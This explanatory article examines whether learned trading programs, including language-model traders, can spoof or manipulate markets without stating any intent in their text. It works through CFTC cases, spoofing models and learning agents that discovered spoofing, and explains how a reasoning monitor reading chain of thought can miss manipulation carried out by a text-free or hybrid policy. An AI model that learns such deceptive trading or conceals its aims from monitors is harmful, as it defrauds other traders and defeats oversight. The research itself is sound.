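# Market manipulation by trading policies that never verbalize intent

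## What counts as market manipulation, and where could a trading policy state its intent?

Market manipulation is trading or placing orders in a way that gives other market participants a false picture of supply, demand or price, so that the manipulator profits from their reaction. Collusion, in which competitors hold back from competing with one another, is a related abuse that usually falls under competition law. Most accounts of either begin with a person who has a plan. But firms can also trade through programs that learn from profit and loss, and such a program might arrive at the same trades even though nobody planned them and no written plan exists. Some of these programs are language models, which can write out their reasoning before they act. Whether a supervisor could find the abuse by reading that reasoning depends on the abuse and on how the program works.

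A case from the US oil futures market shows the kind of behaviour at issue. Shortly after 3 a.m. on 12 February 2018, the highest bid for crude was $60.45 a barrel and the lowest asking price was $60.46. Over about six seconds, one trader placed eight buy orders, each for 40 contracts of 1,000 barrels, at prices from $60.38 to $60.44. Buying interest rose, and the highest bid moved up to $60.46. Just before placing the eighth order, he sold 40 contracts at that price, and the sale filled within a millisecond. He then cancelled all eight buy orders, totalling 320 contracts, before any of them had filled. Seconds later he repeated the sequence with buying and selling swapped, and bought back 40 contracts at $60.44, gaining two cents a barrel on 40,000 barrels, or $800. The timings come from the *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2021)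 of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures markets. The trader settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The exchange's records of those seconds contain bids, a sale and cancellations. Those messages could have come from a person with a plan, or from a program that had only learned, over many thousands of trials, that selling goes better after a large bid. The consent order treats repetition as the sign of a plan. The trader placed more than 19,000 such orders in 27 days and cancelled virtually all of them immediately before or after a genuine order filled, which the order takes as evidence that he was following a fixed strategy and not reacting to the market. That inference is reasonable for a human being but much weaker for a program, because any fixed rule repeats itself, whatever produced it.

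### The order book and its abuses

An exchange keeps a limit order book for each asset, which lists the standing offers to buy and sell and their prices. A limit order adds an offer to the book, where it stays until someone accepts its price. The sender can cancel any unfilled part at any time. A market order trades immediately against the best offer on the other side. The spread is the gap between the highest standing buy price (the best bid) and the lowest standing sell price (the best ask), and it was one cent at the start of the oil example. Traders on that platform could see the total volume at each of at least ten prices on either side, but not who had placed the orders, so nobody else could tell that the eight bids and the sale came from the same person.

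A market maker posts limit orders on both sides of the book, buys at the bid, sells at the ask and earns the spread. High-frequency trading firms had taken over this business on most venues by the late 2000s, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026). Fast traders constantly withdraw and replace their orders. *Continuous-time Modeling of Bid-Ask Spread and Price Dynamics in Limit Order Books* (2013) cites a finding by Hautsch and Huang that about 95% of limit orders in Nasdaq data from 2010 were cancelled. Cancelling an order is so common that a supervisor who flagged cancellations would flag nearly everyone.

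What makes a large bid useful to a manipulator is that other traders react to it. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) gives the usual rule of thumb: when more volume stands on the buy side than on the sell side, the price is more likely to rise next. Volume imbalance puts a number on this. It is the volume at the best bid minus the volume at the best ask, divided by the sum of the two, and Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, call a book buy-heavy when the result is above one third, sell-heavy when it is below minus one third, and neutral in between. In their data on Apple shares from April 2023, market orders to buy arrived about 0.53 times a second when the book was buy-heavy and 0.06 times a second when it was sell-heavy. (This is a correlation. Much of it presumably reflects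 real demand, which is why traders pay attention to the book and why a false bid can work.)

Spoofing exploits that attention. It means placing orders one intends to cancel, in order to mislead others about supply or demand and trade on the other side. The US statute defines it more briefly as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)* applied that definition in May 2026 to a trader in US government bonds. He mostly placed the false orders in bond futures and the genuine ones in the bonds themselves, knowing that the two prices move together, so the false and genuine orders need not be in the same order book. The gain from a single episode can be small. Wageningen University & Research's *JPMorgan and the spoof of July 20th, 2009* describes how JPMorgan placed and cancelled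 six layers of 300-contract orders within 8.7 seconds, which let it sell 100 Treasury futures for $3,743.50 more.

In a pump-and-dump, a trader buys an asset, drives up its price, usually by promoting it to other people, and sells to those who follow. The promotion is part of the manipulation and is aimed at the victims, so it is not the kind of text that reveals a plan to a supervisor. A manipulative round trip is a version without any promotion, in which the trader buys and sells back to zero holdings and expects a profit that comes only from the effect of their own trades on the price.

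In tacit collusion, competitors hold back from competing, without an agreement, because each expects the others to punish cheating. It involves no false signal. For example, two sellers might both charge a high price because each knows the other would respond to a price cut by cutting its own price. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, require punishment as part of the definition, since sellers who misread their market can also set high prices.

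### What a policy is and how reward shapes it

A policy is the rule, learned or written by hand, that maps what a trader observes (the state) to what it does next (the action). In the market-making model of Cartea and colleagues, the state is how much of the asset the program holds and whether the order book is buy-heavy, neutral or sell-heavy. The program can take seven actions: buy or sell one unit by market order, post a small limit order on either side, post a large limit order on either side and cancel it before the next step, or do nothing. A spoof in this model is a large order on one side followed by an order on the other, so no single action is a spoof.

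Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and reward, with no examples of the right action. After each action the program receives a number, the reward, which for a trader is typically the profit made in that step. (Cartea and colleagues subtract a penalty for holding a large position.) Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the discounted return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

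G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ is the reward for the next step, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future rewards count.

The discount factor γ matters a good deal for manipulation because the misleading step comes before the profitable one. The oil trader's bids earned nothing themselves and carried the risk that someone would fill them. He then sold at $60.46 a barrel, when the best bid had been $60.45. On 40,000 barrels, that is a gain of $400, assuming he could have sold all 40 contracts at the earlier price. Suppose a program treated the bids as one step and the sale as the next. With γ = 0.9, the bids would receive credit for 0.9 × $400 = $360 of later profit. With γ = 0, they would receive none, so the sale would give the program no reason to place them. Punishing a competitor has the same structure,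 since a price war costs money now and pays, if at all, through the competitor's later restraint. Tran and Yu train some of their agents with γ = 0 as a check, reasoning that such an agent's credit leaves out everything the rival does in response.

Early in training, the policy chooses more or less at random among the actions it readily tries. In some trials it posts a large bid and then, a step later, an offer to sell. If the sale fills sooner or at a better price than usual, the return that followed the bid is above average, and the training algorithm makes that bid slightly more likely the next time the same state comes up. In the method that Tran and Yu use for language models, "above average" means better than the mean of a group of eight sessions that share the same random draws. After enough rounds, the bid becomes a habit. The algorithm uses only a record of what the policy did and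 a number for how well it went, so a reason for the bid would have no effect on the update.

### Where words could appear

The simplest design is a text-free policy, which outputs only orders. It may be a table with one number for each pair of state and action, or a small neural network. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading systems built on language models, describes fast controllers of this kind that often have fewer than 100,000 parameters and respond within microseconds to milliseconds. A reasoning monitor, a person or model that reads written reasoning to detect misconduct, has nothing to read. An engineer can still inspect the orders, the training records and the reward, but the reward is some version of "profit, minus a penalty for large positions", which an honest market maker could also use.

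A language-model trader reads market information as text and answers with an order. It may first write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought. In Tran and Yu's experiments, the prompt describes the market in plain words, sets the goal of maximising total profit, and shows the last 30 periods and a note the model wrote to itself earlier. The model replies with an action and a new note. The prompt never mentions competition, collusion or punishment. A monitor can search the notes and any chain of thought for verbalized intent, meaning a statement that the model is acting to mislead, manipulate or collude. The operator partly controls how much text there is to read. Tran and Yu ran GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, both with and without reasoning. If the operator switches reasoning off and asks only for a number, the monitor has no stated intent to look for, as with the text-free policy.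 Even a long chain of thought may not mention what drove the order.

Xia and colleagues point out that even light language models take hundreds of milliseconds to respond, which is too slow for high-frequency trading. But spoofing can be done at slower speeds. The oil trader used a mouse and keyboard, and about eight seconds passed between his first bid and his last cancellation.

In a hybrid system, a language model sets goals and a text-free policy places the orders. Xia and colleagues want to keep language-model deliberation off the time-critical path, and they describe planners that set a target, such as cutting technology holdings by 20%, while a lower level carries out the trades. Suppose the planner writes "sell 40 contracts within the next minute at the best price available", and the lower level has learned to post large bids first. The monitor reads an ordinary instruction, which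 is honest because it describes everything the language model requested. A monitor could easily catch a planner that wrote "make the book look buy-heavy before selling", but nothing in the lower level's training requires the planner to write that, or to have any information about how the orders reach the market.

### Effect, function and stated purpose

People who ask whether a program "meant to" manipulate a market often confuse three things. One is the behaviour's effect on prices and other traders, which researchers can measure without a theory of the program's motives. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) describes a simulated market with 500 traders who bid at random around a private valuation, 500 who trade on the gap between the market price and their own valuation, and 10 fast traders who predict prices from the order book. A spoofing strategy that the experimenter wrote by hand made money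 in this market. It hurt the 10 fast traders, and the harm grew with the size of the false orders, up to a limit. The other 1,000 traders did slightly better, presumably because the fast traders could no longer exploit them.

The function of a behaviour is what it contributes to the policy's reward, and it explains why training kept the behaviour. Consider an investor who places a large bid because she wants the shares, then cancels it when bad news arrives. For a few seconds her bid has the same effect on the order book as a spoofer's, but its function is different because she placed it to buy. One way to tell the cases apart is that the investor would still place the bid if it no longer helped a sale on the other side, while a spoofing policy would stop, at least after retraining. Cartea and colleagues make a similar distinction in their model. They count a manipulative sequence as spoofing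 when the program's expected payoff is higher if the large order does not fill, and as manipulation for a round trip when the payoff is higher if it does. Both criteria concern payoffs, so an analyst could apply them to a program that has never produced any text.

The remaining item is the stated purpose, a sentence in the program's own text that states an aim to mislead or collude. A policy that produces no text can learn to spoof, so the function can be present without a stated purpose. Agents may also write about behaviour they never carry out, as did most of those that wrote about price wars in Tran and Yu's experiments. A monitor that reads only text would miss the spoofing policy and might well flag these agents.

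Investigators often have to infer human traders' intent from their orders, too, and the inference can fail. *Energy Trader Tries To Sink CFTC Spoofing Case* (Bott, 2025) reports that an energy trading firm the CFTC had accused of spoofing asked a court in September 2025 to rule in its favour, arguing that the agency had no evidence that the owner intended to cancel the orders when he placed them. The CFTC later agreed to drop the case, according to A&O Shearman's *CFTC Agrees To Dismiss With Prejudice Spoofing Action Against Energy Trading Firm*, but this does not establish that the firm was right. Both sides accepted that the owner had intentions of some sort, whereas with a trading policy it is harder to decide whether a learned function can count as intent in law.

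The question is therefore which abuses a trading policy can commit without stating its purpose in writing. A text-free policy cannot write such a statement, so the evidence needs to show that reward alone can lead to the abuse. For a language model, the evidence must also show that the model can carry out the abuse without first working it out in text. The answer may differ between a two-step spoof and a scheme that runs over many trades and several accounts.

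## How can spoofing be the best policy when no action is labelled spoofing?

Reward alone will lead a policy to spoof if spoofing earns more than the alternatives and training finds whatever earns most. Mathematics can partly answer whether spoofing earns more. *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, November 2023) models a market maker who can send only ordinary orders, and derives when the best strategy includes spoofing. *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (García Arenas, 2025), a doctoral thesis by one of the three, relaxes the model's assumption about how the market reacts.

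Earlier work included spoofing as an explicit option. *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets* (Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, 2020) models an investor who places false buy orders to get more for the shares she is selling. She weighs the gain against an expected fine and spoofs less as the fine rises. The 2023 market maker has no spoofing option and faces no fine.

### The market maker's problem

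The program acts at fixed intervals of five seconds, one second or half a second. The state consists only of the book's tilt ω (buy-heavy, neutral or sell-heavy) and the program's inventory q, which is negative when the program has sold units it must buy back. The state does not include the program's own previous order.

The program then picks one of seven actions. Small orders are for one unit. Limit orders go at the best bid or best ask, and any unfilled part expires before the next step. The spread is ϑ, so a filled limit order earns ϑ/2 relative to the midpoint between bid and ask, and a market order loses the same amount.

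| Action | Chance of trading one unit | Expected trading gain | Book at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small buy limit order | p_buy(ω) | p_buy(ω) × ϑ/2 | drifts as usual |
| Large buy limit order | p_buy(ω) | p_buy(ω) × ϑ/2 | buy-heavy |
| Small sell limit order | p_sell(ω) | p_sell(ω) × ϑ/2 | drifts as usual |
| Large sell limit order | p_sell(ω) | p_sell(ω) × ϑ/2 | sell-heavy |
| Market order to buy | 1 | −ϑ/2 | drifts as usual |
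| Market order to sell | 1 | −ϑ/2 | drifts as usual |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | drifts as usual |

Here p_buy(ω) and p_sell(ω) are the chances that a buy or sell limit order fills within the step, given the state of the book. A large buy and a small buy have the same chance of trading and the same gain, because the model lets at most one unit of a large order fill. They differ only in the last column. In the 2023 model, a large order always tilts the book to its own side, and the tilt remains one step later, when the order has gone.

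The reward for a step is the change in the program's wealth minus a penalty for inventory:

u = (change in wealth) − α(q′)²

where q′ is the inventory after the step. The inventory aversion α sets how costly it is to hold a position, and squaring q′ makes large positions much more costly than small ones. For a buy limit order of either size, writing p for p_buy(ω), the expected reward is

ū = pϑ/2 − α[p(q + 1)² + (1 − p)q²].

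A sell order has the same form, with q − 1 and p_sell(ω). The midpoint price is equally likely to rise or fall by one tick (the smallest price change), so holding a position earns no profit on average and, other things equal, the program does best at zero inventory.

The program maximises the discounted sum of these rewards. The best achievable sum from a given state, V(ω, q), satisfies Bellman's equation:

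V(ω, q) = max over actions a of { ū(ω, q, a) + γ E[V(ω′, q′)] }

The first term is what the action earns now. The second is the discount factor γ times the average value of the state the action leads to. A large order can therefore be the best choice because of the value of the tilted order book it leads to.

To spoof, a program that wants to sell its shares would place a large buy order and then, one step later, a sell order of either size. An honest market maker might send either order alone, so an engineer checking the list of seven actions for a forbidden one would find nothing to remove.

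### From fill probabilities to a spoof

How valuable a tilted book is depends on how much faster orders fill in it. The authors measured this on Nasdaq data for April 2023, leaving out the first and last 15 minutes of each day. They imagined a one-unit order joining the back of the queue at the best price and tracked whether it would have filled before the step ended. For Apple shares and one-second steps the probabilities were:

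| | Sell-heavy book | Neutral book | Buy-heavy book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell order fills | 0.1048 | 0.1286 | 0.1910 |
| Buy order fills | 0.2196 | 0.1499 | 0.1180 |

The other five stocks follow the same pattern, but its strength varies widely. A sell order in Cisco fills about two and a half times as often in a buy-heavy book as in a neutral one (0.0384 against 0.0151), while one in Microsoft fills only 18% more often.

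An illustrative two-step calculation with the Apple figures shows how spoofing can be the best choice. It is much simpler than the authors' solution, which covers an infinite horizon. Suppose a trader holds one unit, the order book is neutral, and only the next two steps count, with no discounting. Suppose also that a large order always tilts the book, a small one leaves it neutral, and a trader who only sells will stop once the unit is sold.

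In "large buy, then sell", the buy fills with probability 0.1499 and the later sale with probability 0.1910, so the expected trading gain is (0.1499 + 0.1910) × ϑ/2 = 0.1705ϑ. After the first step, the trader holds two units with probability 0.1499, for a penalty of 4α, and one unit otherwise, for a penalty of α. The average penalty is 1.450α. The same calculation gives 1.201α for the second step. The other rows of the table were computed the same way.

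| Plan | Expected trading gain | Expected inventory penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Large buy, then sell | 0.1705ϑ | 2.651α |
| Small buy, then sell | 0.1393ϑ | 2.732α |
| Sell, then sell again if still holding | 0.1203ϑ | 1.631α |
| Large sell, then buy | 0.1741ϑ | 2.345α |

"Large buy, then sell" beats "small buy, then sell" for every value of α. The first step is identical, and the sale that follows is 49% more likely to fill (0.1910 against 0.1286), which brings in more money and gets rid of inventory sooner.

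The honest way to sell one unit is to offer it and keep offering it. This plan earns less than "large buy, then sell" but carries much less inventory risk, so the comparison depends on α, the trader's cost of holding one share for one second. "Large buy, then sell" is better when 0.0501ϑ exceeds 1.020α, or when α is below about a twentieth of the spread ϑ (0.049ϑ). Apple's spread averaged about 1.17 cents, which puts the threshold at roughly 0.06 cents. The paper's simulations use values of 0.01 and 0.001 cents, both below this threshold.

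These numbers depend slightly on the assumptions. If the trader keeps offering to sell after reaching zero, the threshold falls to 0.042ϑ. If the book drifts after a small order as Apple's book did, the advantage of the later sale shrinks from 49% to 38% and the threshold is 0.044ϑ.

Of the four plans, "large sell, then buy" scores higher than "large buy, then sell" because buy orders fill so readily in a sell-heavy Apple book. This ranking results from stopping after two steps. Over a long horizon, a trader with little aversion to holding inventory alternates large buys and large sells, each setting up the next, so both plans get both kinds of fill. The plans then differ mostly in the first step, where a buy fills slightly more often than a sell. Under the paper's conditions, the large buy is therefore the best choice for a trader who owns Apple shares in a neutral book at one-second steps.

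A learning algorithm reaches the same answer without needing a plan at the moment of trading. In some trials it holds one unit in a buy-heavy book, sells, and learns that this state is worth 0.0955ϑ − 0.809α with one step remaining. The same holding in a neutral book is worth only 0.0643ϑ − 0.871α. These values don't depend on how the algorithm reached each state. In other trials it places a large bid in a neutral book, arrives in a buy-heavy one, and credits the bid with the higher value. After enough updates, the stored value of a large buy exceeds that of a small one. The algorithm has then learned to place the large bid, which is the first half of a spoof, because it had already learned the value of the second half, selling into a buy-heavy book.

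Training can leave just a table of action values. If inventory runs from −5 to 5, as in the paper's plots, the table has 33 states and 213 values. To trade, the program finds the row for the current state and sends the order with the highest value. The state doesn't include the program's previous order, so when it sells into a buy-heavy book, it has no record of having tilted the book, and it would do the same if someone else had. All the planning took place in training. No single entry contains the spoof, but an analyst can recover it by following the preferred actions from state to state.

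The theory describes the best policy, so it applies to any algorithm that finds that policy. Policy iteration finds it by calculating from known probabilities. Q-learning, which adjusts a table of action values after each trial, also finds it if it tries everything often enough. Experiments must establish whether learning agents find it in practice, and some simulated agents have.

### When the sequence pays

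Cartea and colleagues prove that the best policy spoofs for some range of α if fill probabilities meet two conditions. First, a sell order must be most likely to fill in a buy-heavy book and least likely in a sell-heavy one, with the reverse for buy orders. Second, sells must fill more often than buys in a buy-heavy book, and less often in a sell-heavy one. Within that range of α, the policy spoofs when the program owns shares and the book is sell-heavy, and when it owes shares and the book is buy-heavy. When the book is neutral, it spoofs in at least one of the two positions, owning or owing shares.

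Spoofing can be the best policy for a program that owns Apple shares when the order book is sell-heavy. A sell order then fills with probability 0.1048, the lowest available. A large buy order fills with probability 0.2196 and earns half the spread if it fills. It also makes the book buy-heavy, which gives the next sell order the highest probability of filling.

All six stocks met the conditions at all three step lengths. For each stock, then, some level of inventory aversion makes spoofing optimal, but this does not mean every market maker in Apple would spoof. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so spoofing could still be optimal in a market that fails them. Even so, a firm could check its own market for them before letting a program trade there.

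Inventory aversion determines what the program does within such a market. As α rises from zero, the best action for a program that owns shares changes from a small buy to a large buy, then a large sell, a small sell, and finally a market order that sells immediately at a loss of half the spread. Some of these steps may drop out. Spoofing requires an α low enough that a large buy is best now, but at which a sell limit order is best once the book has tilted. Traders who are more tolerant of inventory spoof more often because a false order that fills does them less harm.

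The authors also prove that a sufficiently averse program will never spoof from a non-zero position, and they give a formula for a safe level of α. The guarantee is of little practical use. For Apple at one-second steps, the formula gives a safe α of about nine times the spread, but the authors say the market maker will not make markets at all unless α is several orders of magnitude smaller than the spread. The formula gives only an upper bound on where safety begins, so a much lower α may also be safe, but the theorem does not establish how low.

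A narrower spread makes spoofing less attractive. A trader who sells with a limit order instead of a market order gains the spread, so as the spread shrinks towards zero, the trader may as well sell immediately. The range of α in which the best policy could spoof shrinks in proportion to the spread.

Spoofing can be the best policy for two reasons. It can return inventory to zero faster, in which case the program does better if the large order does not fill. It can also set up a quick round trip, in which the large buy order fills and the program sells the extra unit into the buy-heavy book it has just created. The round trip earns the spread even if the price does not move. The two reasons were distinguished by comparing the expected payoff with and without a fill, for a program that owns two shares in a sell-heavy book. For Amazon with five-second steps, spoofing was optimal only where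 the program was better off with the fill. For Cisco, both reasons applied, the round trip at low values of α and the return to zero at higher ones.

### Two market makers learning together

A second program could interfere with the first, since a large buy and a large sell placed at the same moment offset each other. Cartea and colleagues simulated two market makers, one with an α ten times the other's, for 50 steps at a time. Neither could observe the other's inventory.

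In one version, each program solved the problem as though it were alone and then met the other in the market. In the other, both started from those solutions and kept learning by Q-learning while they traded together, until neither policy had changed for 100,000 steps. With half-second steps in Amazon and a starting inventory of four units each, the programs that had trained alone carried out 16.2 and 18.3 spoofing sequences on average. After learning together, the more cautious program carried out 1.2 and the other 15.2. In Cisco, the cautious program stopped spoofing entirely. The authors describe this as coordination, in which one program takes advantage of the tilts the other creates. When both started with zero inventory, both kept spoofing often. In all cases, the programs' large orders clashed on under 5% of the occasions when either used one.

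The experiment shows that two programs can divide up the spoofing with no channel between them except the order book. "Coordination" is a fair name for this outcome, but the experiment does not show that either program would respond if the other changed its behaviour, as collusion would require.

The paper's comparison with a market maker trading alone is harder to trust. At half-second steps in Amazon, it reports two different averages, 14.5 and 17.4, for the same cautious program starting alone with the same four units. With 10,000 simulations, these should agree, so the columns are probably in the wrong order. If they are reordered to make the averages consistent, adding a second market maker only modestly increases the number of spoofing sequences when starting with zero inventory, from 27.0 to 30.7 for the cautious program and from 32.4 to 32.8 for the other.

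### How much rests on the assumptions

The most important assumption is that a large order always tilts the book and that the tilt survives the order's withdrawal. The reason given is that other traders react with a delay and add orders on the same side. The paper's Apple data only partly support this. In a buy-heavy book, new buy orders arrived at about 464 shares a second and new sell orders at about 419, based on the reported arrival rates and average sizes. But cancellations removed about 427 shares a second from the buy side and only 304 from the sell side, so the sell side gained more after cancellations. An Apple book that was buy-heavy for whatever reason was still buy-heavy one second later only 43% of the time.

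The authors relax this assumption by letting a large order succeed with probability 1 − κ and otherwise leave the book in one of the other two states. The result still holds if the order makes the intended tilt more likely than it would have been anyway, and each of the other two states less likely. For most of the stocks, this condition allows a κ of between 0.2 and 0.5. For Cisco and Intel, it allows only 0.04 to 0.2, so a large order would have to work nearly every time. García Arenas builds the uncertain tilt into the main model, and his theorem also requires that sells in a buy-heavy book fill about as often as buys in a sell-heavy one.

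For Apple at one-second steps, the condition requires a success rate above 60%. That is high for an order that has already gone, since even a natural tilt lasts the second only 43% of the time. The threshold is lower in the two-step illustration, where, with realistic drift after small orders, "large buy, then sell" beats "small buy, then sell" if the large order works at least about 30% of the time. At a success rate of 60%, it also beats honest selling when α is below about 0.029ϑ.

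In one respect, the model makes spoofing harder than it is in real markets. Its orders lapse after every step, because tracking outstanding orders would complicate the mathematics. A real spoofer can leave the false bid standing while the sale fills, as the oil trader did, so the tilt does not have to outlast the order. Researchers can also estimate how strongly a given order moves the market. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) trains a network on cryptocurrency order data to predict price movements from the size of new limit orders and their distance from the best price. This describes an order's effect in more detail than the model here, in which a tilt either happens or does not.

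The assumption that at most one unit fills favours the spoofer. The paper's justification is that sell market orders are scarce in a buy-heavy book. But the queues at Apple's best bid and best ask averaged about 600 shares each, and a book counts as buy-heavy only if the bid is more than twice the ask, so an order that tilts an average book has to be for over 600 shares. If all of it filled, the inventory penalty would be more than 360,000α a step, against 4α for two shares. Limit orders also tend to fill in bulk when the price is falling through them. The model omits this risk because its price is as likely to rise as to fall after a fill. A rare full fill could outweigh the gains from a long run of successful spoofs. García Arenas finds that manipulation can still arise when the model is extended to include a price trend, orders at several prices, or fills of two units, though two is still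 far fewer than 600.

The fill probabilities in the model never change, so other traders keep trusting the order book even when it repeatedly misleads them. In a real market they might learn to discount large orders, which would shrink the advantage. García Arenas accepts that such adaptation could set off further changes that may or may not settle, but answers that one can test the conditions again at any point. That is true, but if the conditions hold in the April 2023 data, this shows only that spoofing programs of this kind had not yet made traders in that market suspicious, or not enough to break the pattern. He also cites a theoretical model by Williams and Skrzypacz in which spoofing persists even though other traders take it into account.

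The 2023 definition of spoofing mentions only the sequence of the two actions, not whether the trader wanted the large order to fill. Cartea and colleagues acknowledge in slides from February 2024 that it is broader than the US statute, which requires intent to cancel. In the two-step illustration above, the trader is better off with the large buy filled when α is below about 0.089ϑ. That range includes every value at which the plan beats honest selling. By Cartea and colleagues' later payoff test, the plan is therefore manipulation for a round trip and not spoofing. García Arenas's thesis renames the whole sequence "quote-based manipulation".

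García Arenas argues that the large order distinguishes spoofing from market making, even if the trader is happy to buy at the bid and sell at the ask. Only one unit of the order can fill, so an honest market maker would earn exactly the same from a small order and have no reason to place a large one. Choosing the large order therefore shows that the program's aim is to create the tilt. The argument is sound within the model, but it relies on the one-unit assumption, since a real trader may place a large order simply to buy a large amount.

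## Have learning agents found manipulation by themselves in experiments?

Several learning agents have found profitable manipulation in simulated markets, although some had much more help from the experimenters than others. The market-making model above supplies the fill probabilities and lets at most one unit of a false order fill. A learning agent has neither advantage, so it must find a profitable sequence by trial and error and bear the losses from its mistakes.

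### A trader that learned to spoof

David Byrd's *Learning Not to Spoof* replaces the hand-written spoofer described earlier, which profited at the expense of ten fast traders, with a Q-learning agent. The agent observes a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it owns shares, whether it has unfilled orders and whether selling now would meet its profit target. It can buy a fixed quantity at the going price, sell everything it holds, place a bid slightly below the current price, cancel its orders, replace its bid with a fresh one, or do nothing. Its reward is the profit or loss when it closes a position, minus a small charge for every message it sends to the exchange. A bid that it later cancels therefore costs it money, and the agent can profit from that bid only by selling its shares at a better price.

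After ten simulated days of training, the agent made an average of $120,997 a day with bids of 1,500 shares. A second learning agent, which could only buy, sell or wait, made $405. Hand-written policies with the first agent's observations and actions made $48,627 when they spoofed and $517 when they did not.

High profit alone does not prove that the agent spoofed, so Byrd also trained a neural network to recognize spoofing. It takes 20 consecutive messages from one trader and returns a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means spoofing. For each message, its only inputs are whether the message places or cancels an order and whether that order is to buy or sell. Byrd trained it on messages from the simulation, labelling those of the hand-written spoofer as spoofing. The hand-written spoofing policy scored 0.842 on average, the honest one 0.000 and the learning agent 0.755.

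Byrd then used the recognizer to steer the agent away from spoofing in two ways. Reward shaping multiplies the profit from a closed position by one minus the recognizer's score, so a profit of $1,000 after a sequence scored 0.9 counts as $100. In action reranking, the recognizer scores each possible action before the agent chooses, as though the agent had already taken it, and a high score makes the agent less likely to choose that action.

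| Trader | Average recognizer score | Trader's daily profit | Average daily result of the fast traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest policy | 0.000 | $517 | −$1,654 |
| Learning agent that can only buy, sell or wait | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Learning agent, unguided | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Learning agent, reward shaping | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Learning agent, action reranking | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

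(The last column leaves out the fast trader nearest the exchange, whose results Byrd gives separately. The unguided figures are for bids of 2,500 shares.)

Steering reduced the agent's profit by about two thirds. Byrd concludes that the guided agents remain profitable without learning to spoof, but acknowledges that this defines spoofing as a high recognizer score. The table gives some reason to doubt the conclusion. The guided agents earn about 40 times as much as the honest policy, and the fast traders, whom false bids hurt, lose about 50 times as much to them. The guided agents may still be misleading these traders in a way that the recognizer misses, especially as it was trained on one hand-written spoofer and ignores the size of orders. Honest bidding below the market price may also be very profitable here. A comparison with an honest agent that places such bids would help to settle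 this, but neither of the two non-spoofing traders in the table places them.

The experiment also bears on a risk that the analytical model left out, that a false order might fill completely. The unguided agent occasionally suffered catastrophic losses, which Byrd suspects came from such fills. On average, it made about half as much profit with 2,500-share bids as with 1,500-share bids, perhaps for the same reason. Even so, spoofing was far more profitable than honest trading.

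The agent had to learn which actions to use in a spoof, and in what order, but it started with all the actions it needed. Byrd had already written a spoofing policy from the same observations and actions and checked that it made money. A single action let the agent withdraw a bid and post a new one, which is how a spoofer keeps a false bid near the market price. Byrd also gave the agent a connection to the exchange hundreds of times faster than any of the fast traders had. The agent therefore did not invent spoofing from nothing, but any program that trades on a real exchange can also place and cancel bids.

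The earlier paper *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models a trader who moves around a small grid by buying and selling two futures contracts in a rising market. An obstacle, representing a lack of willing sellers, blocks one route to the goal. The trader has four honest actions and four "manipulative" ones that can move the obstacle. With equal costs, manipulation was among the best actions in most positions, and from one position it reached the goal in two steps instead of four. Raising the cost of a manipulative action from 1 to 4.53, to represent a fine, left only honest actions optimal. The researchers computed these results from known probabilities, with the effect of manipulation written into the model. They also chose this grid because manipulation might not be optimal in a more complex one. The study therefore shows how fines can change a manipulator's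 calculation, but not that a trader would discover manipulation.

### Pushing a price up and selling

An agent can also manipulate a price without placing any false orders. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, study a trader whose own purchases raise the price. The trader buys or sells v_t units in period t, with a negative number meaning a sale. The market price S and the price the trader gets, S̃, follow

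S_t = S_{t−1} + f(v_t) + σξ_t

S̃_t = S_{t−1} + κv_t

where f(v) = θ|v|^δ for a purchase, and minus that amount for a sale. The term f is the permanent impact, the part of the price change that remains after the trade. The term κv_t is the temporary impact, an extra cost that affects only the current trade. Random price changes enter through ξ_t, a standard normal draw, and the volatility σ sets their size.

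The exponent δ makes manipulation possible. The researchers set it to 0.1, so a purchase ten times as large moves the price only 1.26 times as much. A trader can thus push the price up with many small purchases and then sell everything at once. They call this a dynamic arbitrage, using a definition from Huberman and Stanzl: a sequence of trades that adds up to zero and has a positive expected cash flow. It is the manipulative round trip described earlier. In this model the expected cash flow over T periods is

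E[X] = −[ Σ_{t=1}^{T−1} f(v_t) × (v_{t+1} + … + v_T) + κ Σ_{t=1}^{T} v_t² ]

The first sum is the effect of each trade on the price of all later ones, and the second is the temporary cost. The random price changes average to zero.

Suppose the trader buys a units in each of 20 periods and sells all 20a units in period 21. After period t, the remaining trades add up to −ta, because the trader must sell whatever it has bought so far. The gain from moving the price is then θa^1.1 × (1 + 2 + … + 20), or 210θa^1.1. The cost is κ(20a² + 400a²), or 420κa². With the paper's values, θ = 0.0001 and κ = 0.0003, the expected profit is

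E[X] = 0.021a^1.1 − 0.126a²

| Units bought per period | Gain from moving the price | Temporary cost | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.00113 | 0.00062 | +0.00051 |
| 0.1 | 0.00167 | 0.00126 | +0.00041 |
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.126 | −0.105 |

Trading 1 unit per period instead of 0.1 multiplies the gain by about 12.6 but the cost by 100, which turns a small profit into a large loss. Nearly all of the cost comes from the final sale. The plan breaks even at about 0.137 units per period and is most profitable at about 0.07. Selling over the last three or four periods instead of one would roughly double the maximum profit, to about 0.0010.

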